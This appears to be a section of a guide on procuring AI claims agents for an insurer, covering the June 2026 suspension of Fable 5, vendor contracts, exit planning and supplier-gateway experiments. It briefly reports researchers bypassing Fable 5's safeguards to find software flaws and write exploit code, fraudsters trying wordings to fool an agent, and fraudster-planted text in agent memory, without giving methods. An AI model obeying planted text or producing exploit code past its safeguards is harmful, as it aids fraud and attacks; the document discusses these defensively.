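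Fraudsters can try hundreds of wordings until one works and then reuse it, so the failure rate on ordinary claims is almost useless for predicting how often they will succeed. The insurer should also hire people to try to fool the new release, test it on every fraudulent email that has worked before, and keep its payment limits whatever the results.

Expert testing also has limits. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company, two governments and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to bypass the model's safeguards before launch. Three days after launch, the US government acted on a report of a way to bypass them.

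### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws, which its safeguards should have prevented. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

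| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives an order, under US export controls, to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm | A developer's automated test loses access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services, with other cloud companies to follow |

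Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. It disputed that the bypass was serious and later said that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit code, though it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Customers lost access even though nobody suggested they had done anything wrong.

Willison (2026), the developer who ran the automated test, recorded the error message, which included an instruction to switch to Opus 4.8. He lost access less than five hours after Anthropic received the order, so customers had at most a few hours' notice on a Friday evening.

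The damage was smaller than it might have been because, as the research firm Gartner points out, Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Still, the British MP Alistair Carns wrote that companies in Britain had been testing the model and hospitals had been piloting it (quoted in CXM, 2026).

If the insurer's vendor had moved the claims agent to Fable 5 on 10 June with no substitute ready, about 6,300 claims would have gone to the insurer's staff over 19 days. The insurer would also have paid about $19,000 in fees for an agent that wasn't working.

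No contract could have kept Fable 5 running, because a vendor can't promise to disobey the law. Anthropic couldn't have given longer notice, because it had none. The insurer would probably not have recovered its losses, since most contracts contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party that can't perform because of an event outside its control. According to Terms.Law, a legal website, most service level agreements also exclude downtime caused by a government order, so 19 days without service could cost the vendor nothing.

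A contract could have secured more modest protections:

- **A second model.** The vendor keeps another model ready, and the insurer tests it in advance. In June, Opus 4.8 would have been enough.
- **A quick warning.** The vendor tells the insurer within an hour of learning that a model has gone or is about to go. GSA's clause allows five business days, which would have run until at least the following Friday.
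- **No service, no fee.** The fee stops when the agent does, whatever the cause.
- **A way out.** Terms.Law would let force majeure excuse the vendor from paying damages but give the customer a right to leave if the outage goes on too long. The insurer might choose ten days.
- **A new test on return.** The Fable 5 that came back in July had a different filter, so the vendor should treat it as a new release.

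In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, the trade journalist McCann (2026) quotes a company founder who gives the same advice to "plan a second model into the contract". The law firm Bristows recommends re-examining clauses on force majeure, export control, legal compliance and suspension.

Buyers may have export-control obligations of their own. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, warns that a company whose agents automatically send data to an export-controlled model may have to keep foreign employees from using that model, even indirectly. An insurer with a claims office abroad might not know that its agent had started using such a model. The contract should require the vendor to tell the buyer before switching to a controlled model, and to offer another model for the staff affected.

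### Leaving the vendor

A second model does not help if the vendor itself goes bankrupt, raises its price too far or keeps missing its deadlines. The insurer then has to move its claims elsewhere, and it needs several things from a vendor that is about to lose the contract.

| What the insurer needs | What to ask for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claims data | A full export in a documented format | Records are missing, so the insurer should check the export against its own payments |
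| Agent memory | Every saved note, with its date and the session that created it | Some notes are mistaken, or contain text that a fraudster planted |
| Instructions | The insurer's own text, all its past versions and the tool descriptions | They may not work as well with another model |
| Logs | The complete numbered set, including records on hold for an investigation | The vendor deletes its copy before anyone finds a gap |
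| Unfinished work | A list of open claims and of payments with no known result | The new agent pays a claim that the old one has already paid |
| Access | A list of every key, account and scheduled job | A forgotten key keeps working |

The vendor can reasonably keep its own internal prompts, which other customers also use, but it should not hold the only copy of the insurer's instructions. OpenAI let customers store reusable prompts on its platform, but in June it told them to move the text into their own software by 30 November. Customers that already had a copy would have found this much easier.

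The insurer should move in stages, starting with a practice export months before it plans to leave. Once the new agent has passed its tests, the insurer can send it new claims while the old agent finishes the open ones. The insurer should then cancel the old vendor's keys itself and watch for attempts to use them, since a leftover token exposed Zscaler in the Drift theft.

The vendor should delete the insurer's data last, after the insurer has checked its own copies. A deletion certificate is a signed statement that lists what the vendor has deleted, where it was, and when the remaining backups will expire. It gives the insurer a specific promise to enforce if a copy turns up, though it can't prove that none survives. The certificate has to cover the vendor's suppliers too. Anthropic, for instance, requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5. If the agent used that model until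 its last day, the vendor couldn't truthfully certify complete deletion until a month later. Some laws also require vendors to keep certain logs, and the certificate should list these as exceptions.

The insurer also needs a fallback for handling claims if it has to leave suddenly, such as another vendor's agent, an outside claims firm or its own staff. A fallback that nobody has used for a year may no longer work, so the insurer could routinely send it 5% of ordinary claims, or about 500 a month. A month without mistakes would support an upper bound of 0.6% on the fallback's failure rate. The insurer would have to pay for two services to keep this check running.

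### Experiments in changing the supplier

Waghmare and Sufi tested one technical part of such a move in November 2026. They built a gateway, the Open Process Control Plane (OPCP), that sits between an agent and the suppliers that carry out its requests. A supplier here is whoever performs the action, such as a payment company, and not necessarily the language model's provider. The buyer keeps its process, data rules and approval rules in its own files, so it can replace a supplier without rewriting them.

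The main experiment tested four programs on 50 variations of each of 12 situations, such as a refusal or a lost reply, for a total of 2,400 runs. One program was OPCP, and another was a cautious program that the researchers assembled from standard techniques. The third tried another supplier after any error, and the fourth stopped after any error. A separate ledger recorded what each supplier actually did.

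When a supplier clearly refused a request, OPCP and the cautious program moved to the next supplier and completed all 50 runs, with no duplicates. The program that always stopped completed none. When the first supplier did the work but the request timed out because its reply was lost, the program that always retried had a second supplier repeat the work in all 50 runs. OPCP avoided this by stopping and reporting an unknown result. But it also stopped in the 50 runs where the first supplier timed out before doing anything and a retry would have been safe, because no program can tell from a timeout alone whether the work was done.

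The insurer would face this choice if it changed payment companies during a working day. Its gateway holds payments whose result is unknown, so that hold should apply to the new company too.

Another experiment shut the program down partway through a request and restarted it with the suppliers in reverse order. All 60 runs eventually reported success, but 25 had performed the action more than once. In 20 of those, OPCP had kept its records only in memory, so after restarting it repeated the work with the other supplier. Saving the records to disk prevented these duplicates. The other five happened because the original supplier didn't recognise a repeated request, which the buyer's software can't fix. The insurer should therefore ask a new payment company whether it rejects duplicate requests.

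OPCP can also check a record that a change of supplier left the buyer's rules intact and passed its tests. Waghmare and Sufi tried all 160 possible records in a simplified version, and the software accepted four, including one with no test cases. A new vendor could produce a similar record, so the insurer should ask which cases the vendor ran.

The gateway added little delay. With 128 suppliers to choose from, a typical request took 0.26 milliseconds if the buyer had fixed the order of suppliers and 1.41 milliseconds if the software scored them all.

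These results apply much more to handling errors than to leaving a vendor. Waghmare and Sufi designed both the software and the tests, and ran everything on one computer with scripted requests, simulated suppliers and no language model. They did not measure how long it takes to negotiate a contract, move data or retrain staff. The cautious program matched OPCP on every measured fault outcome, so a competent engineer could get the same protection against duplicates without OPCP.

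The insurer could get a better idea of how much work switching vendors would take by running 100 old claims through a second vendor's agent, with a dummy bank account, and recording the hours its staff spend getting the agent to work.
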